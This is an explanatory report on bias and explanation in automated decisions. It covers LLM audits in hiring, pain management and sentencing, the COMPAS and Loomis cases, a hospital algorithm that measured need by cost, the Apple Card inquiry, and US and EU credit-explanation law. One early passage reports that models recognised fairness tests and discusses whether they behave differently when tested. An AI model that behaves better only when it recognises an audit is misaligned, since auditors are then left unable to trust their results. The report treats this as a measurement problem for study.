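Newer models often show smaller gaps than older ones, or gaps in the opposite direction. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications with Black- and White-sounding names. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose to interview White candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. Every newer model tested showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black candidates. Most of the newer models also favoured women, whereas GPT-3.5 favoured men. GPT-5.4-mini,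 released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They changed only the names, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions or rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. The hiring results were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one an earlier study found in charitable aid, but the lending and triage results were not.

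A model might behave better because it recognises a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models the earlier requests and asked what they were for, the models described comparisons of identical applications as a test for fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models ranked identical candidates equally, but they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a racial preference. The researchers therefore relied on rankings of candidates with different qualifications, which the models described as a fairness test only 2% of the time.

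Neither of these studies asked the models for reasons. Gao and colleagues allowed only "yes" or "no", and Vohra and Ravikiran asked for numbers. Both studies' results are encouraging about the models' decisions, at least with simple prompts, but do not show whether newer models give more complete explanations.

### Medical and legal recommendations

Doctors in the United States have undertreated pain in minority patients, and a language model could learn to do the same from medical writing. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models on matched cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction. For rated pain, every comparison ruled out a true gap of a full point on the ten-point scale.

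The results for opioids were less precise, and the first part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid, which would matter a great deal to patients. The choice of model mattered more than the patient's identity. Models gave the same White man the high dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. Young and Matthews did not analyse the short rationale that the models wrote for each recommendation.

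Omar and colleagues got a different result with nine models and 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often directed patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as for others. Clinical guidelines did not support the differences. The two studies used different tasks and labels, so they don't directly contradict each other, and a model could rate pain equally and still make unequal referrals.

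Random variation makes such findings hard to interpret. Young and Matthews cite an experiment by Purkayastha and colleagues in which adding demographic descriptions changed 20.3% of six models' answers to medical exam questions. But they also cite work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which repeating an unchanged request altered between 2.5% and 23.7% of decisions, depending on the model. An auditor therefore needs to know how often a model's answers change when the request stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that the clinical accuracy of specialised medical models may make their explanations seem more trustworthy than they are.

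In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) had 16 models sentence defendants in Chinese criminal cases. They changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or ethnicity or the judge's age, and left out cases where the fact was legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation can be in a bribery case. They found bias in all the models, strongest for demographic facts. Unlike in Gao and colleagues' hiring test, newer models were not significantly fairer.

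Models whose sentences were closer to those of real judges tended to be more biased. This may be because the real sentences contain some of the same disparities, in which case training a model to match them more closely could make it less fair.

### How names, context and the form of the question change the result

Several of these results conflict. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured Black and female candidates. In a Singapore study, however, Tan and colleagues removed names from 100 résumés and added details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering to suggest one of four ethnicities and either sex. The models they tested favoured résumés whose details were associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

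The wording of a job advertisement can also affect which candidates a model favors. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that six small open models gave women lower recommendation scores when the advertisement used words like "competitive" and "decisive". Advertisements that stressed cultural fit and tradition lowered the scores of non-White candidates. An employer could therefore find no gap when testing a model with one advertisement, then create a gap by rewriting the advertisement.

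A test for racial bias can give different results depending on how it signals the user's race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, had models answer 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and legal problems. They signalled race by name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. Names usually produced almost no average gap between the answers given to Black and White users, but dialect and labels often produced one. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favour Black users with some signals and White users with others.

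The type of signal affected responses more than the race it suggested did. When the type of signal was the same, responses changed in almost the same way for Black and White users (a correlation of 0.98). For users of the same race with different types of signal, the correlation was only 0.66. A name may also suggest a person's class or age, and dialect changes the wording of the whole request, so neither isolates race. A test based only on names can miss a disadvantage for people who write in a particular dialect.

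The form of the question alone can create an apparent gap between groups. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, compared résumés that differed only in the activities and interests section. When they forced models to choose between two résumés, some ethnic groups appeared to be selected at as little as 0.39 times the comparison group's rate, far below the four-fifths threshold. But the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, most models declared one at least 94% of the time, and the gap disappeared. When the models scored résumés one at a time, the common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

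Lenders and employers that want to use a language model should therefore test it with their own instructions and forms, and with several signals of each protected attribute. They should repeat some requests unchanged to measure random variation, and rerun the test whenever they change the prompt or the supplier updates the model.

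## Evidence from systems in use in courts, hospitals and lending

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what there was to find because they had built the bias into the system or chosen cases that showed it. People who study a system in use start with scores that real defendants, patients or customers have already received, and don't know in advance whether anything is wrong with those scores.

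### A risk score in Florida

COMPAS, the proprietary rearrest score, comes from Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. The software uses facts from a person's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire to produce several scores from 1 to 10. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested the scores on people who had received them, using the method described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of 18,610 people, excluded those scored at later stages such as probation, and matched the rest to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They had two years of information on 7,214 people. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending and counted a new arrest as reoffending.

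| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Score of 5 or more, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Score of 4 or less, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people who scored 5 or more | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased because Black defendants with no new arrest were almost twice as likely as white defendants with no new arrest to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that the scores predicted reoffending equally well for both races. Issues in Science and Technology's *What is “Fair”?* explains that, under the company's standard of fairness, a judge who sees a particular score can infer the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. The figures of 63% and 59% roughly fit this standard. When groups have different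 rearrest rates, an imperfect score can't satisfy both Northpointe's standard and ProPublica's.

Chouldechova's equation gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap in false positive rates follows from the groups' different rearrest rates. Suppose that in each group 61% of people with higher-risk scores were rearrested, and that 63% of those rearrested had higher-risk scores, as was true of all defendants together. The false positive rates would then be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a gap of 16 points instead of 21. Most of the disparity would therefore remain even if the score were equally good for both groups by those two measures. Whether the different rearrest rates excuse the disparity depends partly on whether they reflect differences in offending or in policing, which arrest records can't show.

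Other researchers criticized the analysis. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* argues that ProPublica used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias. In *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found an important mistake in how the reporters assembled their two-year reoffending data, which many later fairness studies have reused. Such a mistake affects some measures more than others. For instance, if a sample contains too many reoffenders, the score will seem to predict reoffending better than it does, but the false positive rate will not change, because it is calculated only from people with no new arrest.

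### Sentencing with a secret formula

In the same year, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use COMPAS in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. A report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS chart that rated him high risk on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the chart, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision. He was sentenced to a total of six years in prison and five years under supervision.

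Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score without knowing how the software weighed the facts, and Northpointe treats that weighting as a trade secret. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* that he had seen the score and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as a count of 12 earlier arrests. She reasoned that he could have pointed out any mistakes in them, and that the trial judge had seen no more than he had.

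This is only a partial explanation, as if the invented lender had shown the refused applicant her income, years of credit history and score of 44, but not the formula. She could notice a mistyped income, but not that the formula gave credit history too much weight.

Loomis and the State disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought that the software counted being male as a risk factor. The State said that it assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Men reoffend more often than women on average, so counting sex as a risk factor would raise men's scores, while comparing each person with others of the same sex would give a woman a higher score than an otherwise identical man.

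The court approved the use of sex because it "promotes accuracy", without deciding which account was true. But if the State was right, a score of 9 meant a lower risk for a woman than for a man, and a judge would need to know that. ProPublica found a similar difference in Florida, where 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating.

No justice dissented, but the court put limits on how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report that contains a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

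- the company keeps the weights secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have asked whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk
- nobody has yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin, and its accuracy needs constant monitoring
- its designers did not intend it for sentencing

The warning about race gives a judge no figure and no way to adjust a particular defendant's score. A judge with a COMPAS chart is in a similar position to the people in Goyal and colleagues' lending experiment who saw no explanations. Learning that the model had failed a fairness test did not significantly change those people's decisions.

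Secrecy also makes it harder to combine the score with other evidence. According to Bradley, Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the score doesn't reflect. But someone who doesn't know the weights can't easily tell which circumstances it already reflects. A judge who sees a high score and then lengthens the sentence because of a long criminal record may be counting the record twice.

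In a concurring opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked but got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused without giving a reason.

The trial judge later said that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score. Nobody can check that claim, but it helped persuade the Wisconsin Supreme Court to uphold the sentence. SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records that Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to consider the secrecy and the use of gender and race. Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* notes that the Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the Wisconsin decision in place.

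### Was secrecy the more basic problem?

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that the debate over COMPAS should have started with transparency rather than fairness. Definitions of fairness conflict, so arguments about them may never end, but a court could insist on a formula that everyone can read. They regard this transparency as a kind of procedural fairness. They also point out that mistakes about a secret formula, including those made by its critics, can go unnoticed for years.

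Their main example is age. According to Northpointe's documentation, the raw score falls by a constant amount for each year of age. Rudin and colleagues tested this by looking at the lowest score at each age. These scores mostly belonged to people with no earlier record, so they should show the effect of age alone. They would form a straight line if the documentation were correct, but each year lowered the score by about 0.056 points up to age 33, by 0.033 until about 50, and by 0.021 after that.

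ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score after accounting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. But the reporters had sorted people into three age bands, so their calculation treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. If the Black defendants in a band were younger on average, part of the effect of age would have looked like an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their curve for age from the score and found that adding race to a model that already included criminal history barely improved its predictions of the remainder. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

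They call this a hypothesis because they lacked the answers to 22 relevant questions about work, education and drug use. Those answers may affect the score a lot, since criminal history explained surprisingly little of it. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that, before the story was published, Northpointe told the reporters that its formula included education and whether a defendant had a job, but did not share the calculations.

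The criticism does not affect the error rates in the table, because ProPublica calculated them by counting people, without assuming anything about the formula. Rudin and colleagues themselves found that a model based only on age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard. Its scores would be easy to explain completely ("you scored high because you are 20"), but the racial gap in false positives would remain. Publishing the COMPAS formula would have shown whether it used race or close proxies for it, but people would still have had to decide whether the unequal error rates were acceptable.

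The case for openness is stronger for mistakes about individuals. Rudin and colleagues found people with long criminal records and very low risk scores. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, and the lowest possible score for violence. The researchers could not tell whether a clerk had made a mistake, the software had miscalculated, or the formula really did rate this person as low risk. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on their paper, highlights an error in the other direction, which led to a man being denied parole.

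In its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant disputed how complicated its software is, answering an earlier article that had also counted 137 inputs. The company says that most of these identify a person's needs, and that the risk score does not use them. The documentation that Rudin and colleagues studied supports this. By their count, the general score uses 26 questionnaire items and two ages. At the 1% rate of typing mistakes assumed earlier, about a quarter of forms with 28 entries would contain an error, instead of almost three-quarters. This favours the company, but a defendant still can't find out how much any of the 28 entries counts towards the score.

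Jails and courts still use and test COMPAS. A recent evaluation, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, covers four years at a New Mexico jail that had last validated the tool in 2020. It gives much the same reason for repeated testing as the Wisconsin court did, namely that institutions and the people in them change. But the jail wants to predict misconduct in custody to assign housing and security staff. A tool could do this well and still have unequal error rates when courts use it to decide whom to release.

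### A hospital programme that measured need by cost

Outsiders in Broward County had the outcomes but not the formula. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had far better access for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, their study of a commercial score that American hospitals use to find patients for "high-risk care management". This care includes extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Scores of this type cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

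The researchers examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year. It did not use race as an input. Hospitals then treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need.

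Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly, and her care cost her insurer $9,000 last year. The other misses appointments because she struggles to get time off work, and her care cost $7,200. The second patient may well get the lower score. If her doctor asked why, the hospital could say that the software predicts lower costs for her because she saw few specialists and had low bills. This explanation is faithful, and it sounds reasonable because people who need little care are usually healthier, so the doctor would have little reason to object.

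A fairness test that checked only whether the software predicted cost equally well for both groups would also have missed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing how ill Black and White patients with the same score were. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than White patients' 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Their care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer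 and colleagues attribute the lower cost to barriers such as transport and work, and to the way doctors and patients deal with each other, including bias and a lack of trust.

To see how much this mattered, researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups near the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a hospital can't know in advance, so a real model could not raise the share this much.

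The researchers then trained three models on the same kind of data but gave each a different outcome to predict, known as the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated highest:

| What the model predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
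| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost almost doubled the Black share of the group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, so a hospital that only wanted to save money might prefer the original. But a programme meant to help people manage serious illness should probably select patients by how ill they are.

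Doctors corrected little of the bias. Among patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and by the researchers' own test the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. The doctors knew their patients and had extra information from their records, but a doctor who considers one patient at a time cannot easily notice that Black patients are sicker on average than other patients with the same score.

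Once the researchers had measured the gap, they could tell why it existed and what to change because they knew what the software predicted. This explanation was about how the developers had designed the system. An explanation of one patient's result would have listed her diagnoses and bills without mentioning that cost is a poor measure of need.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. At publication, they were working together on a better version.

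### The Apple Card inquiry

In the Apple Card case, the regulator found no unlawful discrimination, but it found that the bank had explained its decisions badly.

Apple launched its credit card in August 2019 with Goldman Sachs, which decided who got one and on what terms. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders replied that he had also received much better terms than his wife. Within days, the bank reviewed both cases and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

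New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, investigated the Apple Card and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Its staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the card's launch and the first complaints. They found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. They also found no evidence of intentional discrimination and no violation of the rules on disparate impact.

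A husband and wife who share a home and money may still differ in ways that matter to a lender. In some of the couples who complained, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. The spouses typically had different credit scores too. The bank could explain every decision in the complaints to the Department of Financial Services by citing lawful factors such as income, debt and missed payments.

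The regulator used regression, which estimates how much difference an applicant's sex makes when other characteristics are held constant. Like a matched-pair test, regression would show no problem with the invented lender, whose formula does not use sex. So the Apple Card finding is good evidence that the bank did not treat similar men and women differently. It is much weaker evidence about whether women in general got as much credit as men, or whether any difference was justified by how reliably each group repaid. The regulator's report gives no approval rates or average credit limits by sex, so readers can't calculate an impact ratio.

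The regulator noted that lawful inputs such as income and credit history can reflect a long history of discrimination. If couples more often put the mortgage in the husband's name, for example, wives will tend to have thinner credit files, and a lender that treats equivalent files equally can still offer them less.

The Department of Financial Services criticized the bank's customer service and transparency. The law required the bank to give reasons only to people it refused, so a customer with a surprisingly low limit might get no explanation. Customers also had to wait six months before appealing. The department thought that the bank had been unprepared for customers' surprise, partly because of pressure to launch the card by a set date, and that better explanations could have prevented some of the confusion.

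A good explanation might have convinced the entrepreneur's wife that her limit followed from her credit file, but it could not have shown her how the bank treated women in general. That took data on hundreds of thousands of people. Without an explanation, the couple naturally suspected discrimination. They probably weren't in the regulator's data, because they lived in a state where spouses own property jointly by law, and New York is not one.

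The bank dropped the six-month wait soon after the complaints. The card's website now describes the information the bank uses. In June 2020 the bank and Apple also introduced a programme that gives some refused applicants a list of steps towards approval, such as paying down debt. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. The programme offers the kind of recourse that counterfactual explanations are meant to provide, and adds a promise from the bank to approve people who complete the steps.

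### What studies of real systems add

Experiments rarely reveal a fault that nobody thought to include. A decision about what to predict, made long before any doctor saw a score, disadvantaged Black patients, though nobody at the hospital or the manufacturer seems to have intended this. Researchers testing how doctors respond to explanations would have taken that decision for granted.

Real cases also show how people behave when a decision has consequences. Doctors chose which patients to enrol in the programme, and their choices barely changed its racial make-up. A bank that had made customers wait six months for an appeal reviewed two cases within days once they attracted public attention. An online experiment can't easily reproduce either situation.

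It is hard to tell what an explanation changed just by observing a system in use. No one randomly assigned Wisconsin judges to read the court's warnings, so a change in sentencing afterwards could have had many other causes. Apple Card customers received better explanations and a faster appeal process at around the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

Outcomes are also often missing, and not only for refused borrowers. When a judge detains a defendant because of a high score, there is little chance to find out whether the score was right. The hospital data were better in this respect because the researchers could see patients' health whatever their score, but the records include only diagnosed illnesses. The Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than the White patients (4.3 a year compared with 4.9) despite being sicker, so the real difference in illness may be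 larger than Obermeyer and colleagues measured.

Whether COMPAS and the hospital's software appeared fair depended on the measure used, and the same might have been true of the Apple Card. More data would not settle which measure is right, although in the hospital's case the purpose of the programme gives a fairly clear answer.

Each investigation also depended on unusual access. Florida has a strong open-records law, the academic hospital had both the scores and the health records, and a financial regulator can demand a bank's files. Without such access, testing often falls to the developer. ProPublica cites a 2013 review of 19 American risk assessment methods by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh. They found that most of the methods had been tested for accuracy in only one or two US studies, often by the people who had developed them.

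It also matters whether other people can check the investigators' work. ProPublica published its data, which let Barenstein find the mistake in its two-year samples and let Rudin and colleagues test its assumption about age. Obermeyer and colleagues could not release patients' records but did publish their code and an artificial data set. The New York regulator published its conclusion without the applicants' data, so anyone else would find it much harder to detect a similar mistake in its regression.

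## What the law requires: reasons, fairness tests or both

A refused borrower in the United States has a legal right to the main reasons for the refusal. Until July 2026, federal credit rules also recognised claims against a neutral formula that put women at an unjustified disadvantage. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then stopped recognising those claims but did not change the duty to give reasons. It could do this because the law treats explaining a decision and avoiding unequal effects as separate duties.

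### The letter a refused borrower gets

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses her, it must either give specific reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The letter must also state that credit discrimination is illegal and name the agency that enforces the ban, but it doesn't have to include any evidence about whether the lender discriminates.

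The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. The commentary's example is "age of automobile", which the lender must disclose even if the applicant can't see how her car relates to repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can list "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

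The invented lender could therefore write only "income, length of credit history". The full explanation in the opening example was much more detailed and gave the applicant her points for each input. If a clerk had typed her income as 52 instead of 64, she would be unlikely to notice from the word "income" alone.

The commentary allows a lender to choose the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either all applicants or people who only just passed. Compared with all applicants, the refused woman loses 4 points on income and 2 on credit history, so income comes first. Suppose people who just pass have an average income of 56 and 12 years of history. Compared with them, she loses 2 points on income and 4 on history, so history comes first. The choice of baseline changed her SHAP explanation in the same way, and the law allows either baseline.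 A lender with only two factors would probably list both, but one with 30 factors could send the same person quite different lists of four reasons, depending on the baseline.

In 2022 the CFPB warned lenders that they could not use an algorithm if its complexity kept them from giving specific reasons. A later circular told them not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one. The CFPB withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. But they had only interpreted the regulation, which has no exception for complex models, so a lender that can't explain its model must still give applicants accurate reasons.

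### The rule that removed disparate impact

The National Consumer Law Center's analysis, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, quotes the old standard. A practice could be illegal if it had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice if it served a legitimate business need that less unequal means could not reasonably meet as well.

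In a claim against the invented lender, a woman refused a loan might have shown that it approved 60% of men and 39% of women. The lender might have replied that income and credit history predict repayment. She could then have pointed to the formula described earlier, which was equally accurate but less unequal. She would not have had to prove that anyone wanted to exclude women.

The CFPB published its new rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Under the revised commentary, neutral criteria are illegal only if they work as proxies that the lender designed or applied with the intent to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

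The same woman would now need evidence of the lender's purpose. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) gives emails and other documents as examples. Her refusal letter can't provide this evidence, because it would cite credit history whatever the lender's motive for using it. The approval rates might still help her, because the CFPB left the courts to decide whether statistical imbalances alone can establish intentional discrimination. One industry group had asked it to declare that they cannot.

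The rule does not change § 1002.9, which contains the duty to give reasons. It amends the sections on discouraging applicants, evaluating applications, special credit programmes and self-testing. Under a revised comment that refers to § 1002.9, lenders must still notify people who don't qualify for a special programme. NCLC, which opposes the rule, also lists the notices among the unchanged parts.

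The rule may make lenders more cautious about testing themselves. Some asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating the make-up of their applicant pool to check for discrimination. The CFPB declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The revised commentary also covers criteria meant to give a group an advantage, so a lender that changed its formula only to approve more women might worry about complaints from men. A lender that could show its new formula measured credit experience better would probably be safer.

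### The case for the rule and the case against it

The CFPB's main argument is about wording. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The employment and housing laws under which the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims contain phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable", but the credit law has no such phrases. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, including one stating that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB considers these reports too weak to outweigh the text Congress passed.

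Opponents reasonably reply that another section of the Fair Housing Act has no language about effects either, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. That section forbids discrimination in property loans and similar transactions "because of" race, sex and other listed traits. The CFPB answers that the section also exempts appraisers who consider factors other than those traits, and that this exemption would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal. The credit law has no similar exemption. But the CFPB acknowledges in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after the original section, which makes it poor evidence of what the original words meant.

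The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the credit law allows disparate impact claims, and a court could reasonably go either way. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does and two more have assumed so without deciding, though the Supreme Court vacated one of the first two decisions on other grounds.

The CFPB also worries that lenders will take race and sex into account when designing their policies, or avoid useful new policies, because they fear being sued over the results. It thinks balancing outcomes by race could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Opponents reply that the CFPB gave no examples of lenders doing this. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the CFPB received opposed the change, and many commenters argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision.

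The CFPB responds that a lender still breaks the law if it uses a neutral factor as a pretext, and that disparate impact liability could discourage AI models that expand access to credit. This doesn't address the hardest cases, in which nobody intended to discriminate, as apparently happened with the hospital software that predicted costs. If a lender made a comparable mistake, the new regulation would not forbid the result, however large the gap between groups. The CFPB accepts this and attributes it to Congress.

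On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. They are challenging the end of disparate impact and the rule's new limits on both the ban on discouraging applicants and the programmes that let lenders reserve credit for disadvantaged groups, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the organisation that represents them alongside the Legal Defense Fund. An earlier suit by the National Fair Housing Alliance, in Washington, also argues that the CFPB's acting director had no authority to issue the rule.

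Some of the press release's evidence concerns mortgages, including higher refusal rates for applicants of colour with similar credit scores and incomes. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so the rule matters more for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Borrowers seeking these must now rely on state law or persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the statute. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws.

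### Other federal agencies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces the credit discrimination law, followed with an announcement on 7 August, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*. The commissioners voted 2–0 to stop bringing disparate impact claims, and the FTC also agreed to relax some obligations in three earlier settlements. It will still bring cases of intentional discrimination.

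The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* also attacks the methods of measurement, calling the inference of race from surname and address "dodgy" and listing the four-fifths rule among other suspect methods. Both methods have faults. But random mistakes about people's race usually make a gap look smaller, as in the earlier example of guessing sex from first names, so they are a weak reason to dismiss an observed gap. Mistakes related to income or neighbourhood are a better reason for doubt. A company may also find a measure of unequal treatment useful internally, even if no agency will sue over it.

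The advocacy group Free Press argues in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that the FTC has the power to bring disparate impact claims over credit. The courts now have to resolve the same dispute about the statute for the CFPB.

In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large national banks, issued guidance for its examiners. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the Trump administration's term for AI. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that examiners should consider how a bank uses AI but not treat it as a unique kind of risk. The guidance isn't binding, though banks usually follow such documents closely.

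Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the OCC's framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The complaint combines two problems, unclear reasons and unequal approval rates. Regulation B already prohibits denying credit without clear reasons, whatever the OCC tells its examiners. But a bank that gives clear reasons and approves far fewer women may not be breaking any federal credit rule, and examiners who check only its denial letters would not find that gap.

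### Colorado's right to see and correct the data

Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show a customer all the data that AI used to deny a loan or account, and provide a way to correct mistakes.

This fills an important gap in the federal notice. The refused woman would see "income: 52", not just "income", and could send in a payslip showing 64. But all three duties concern only her own case. If the invented lender kept its formula, its approval rates would still be 60% and 39%, even with perfectly accurate data about every applicant.

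### European rights to an explanation

European law entitles people to more detailed explanations. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on what this phrase means and which decisions it covers in two cases about credit scores.

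In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, decided in December 2023), a person who had been refused a loan asked a German credit agency how it had calculated their score. The agency kept the weights secret and argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender would not have the information to give one.

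In CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard. The Court suggested that showing how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

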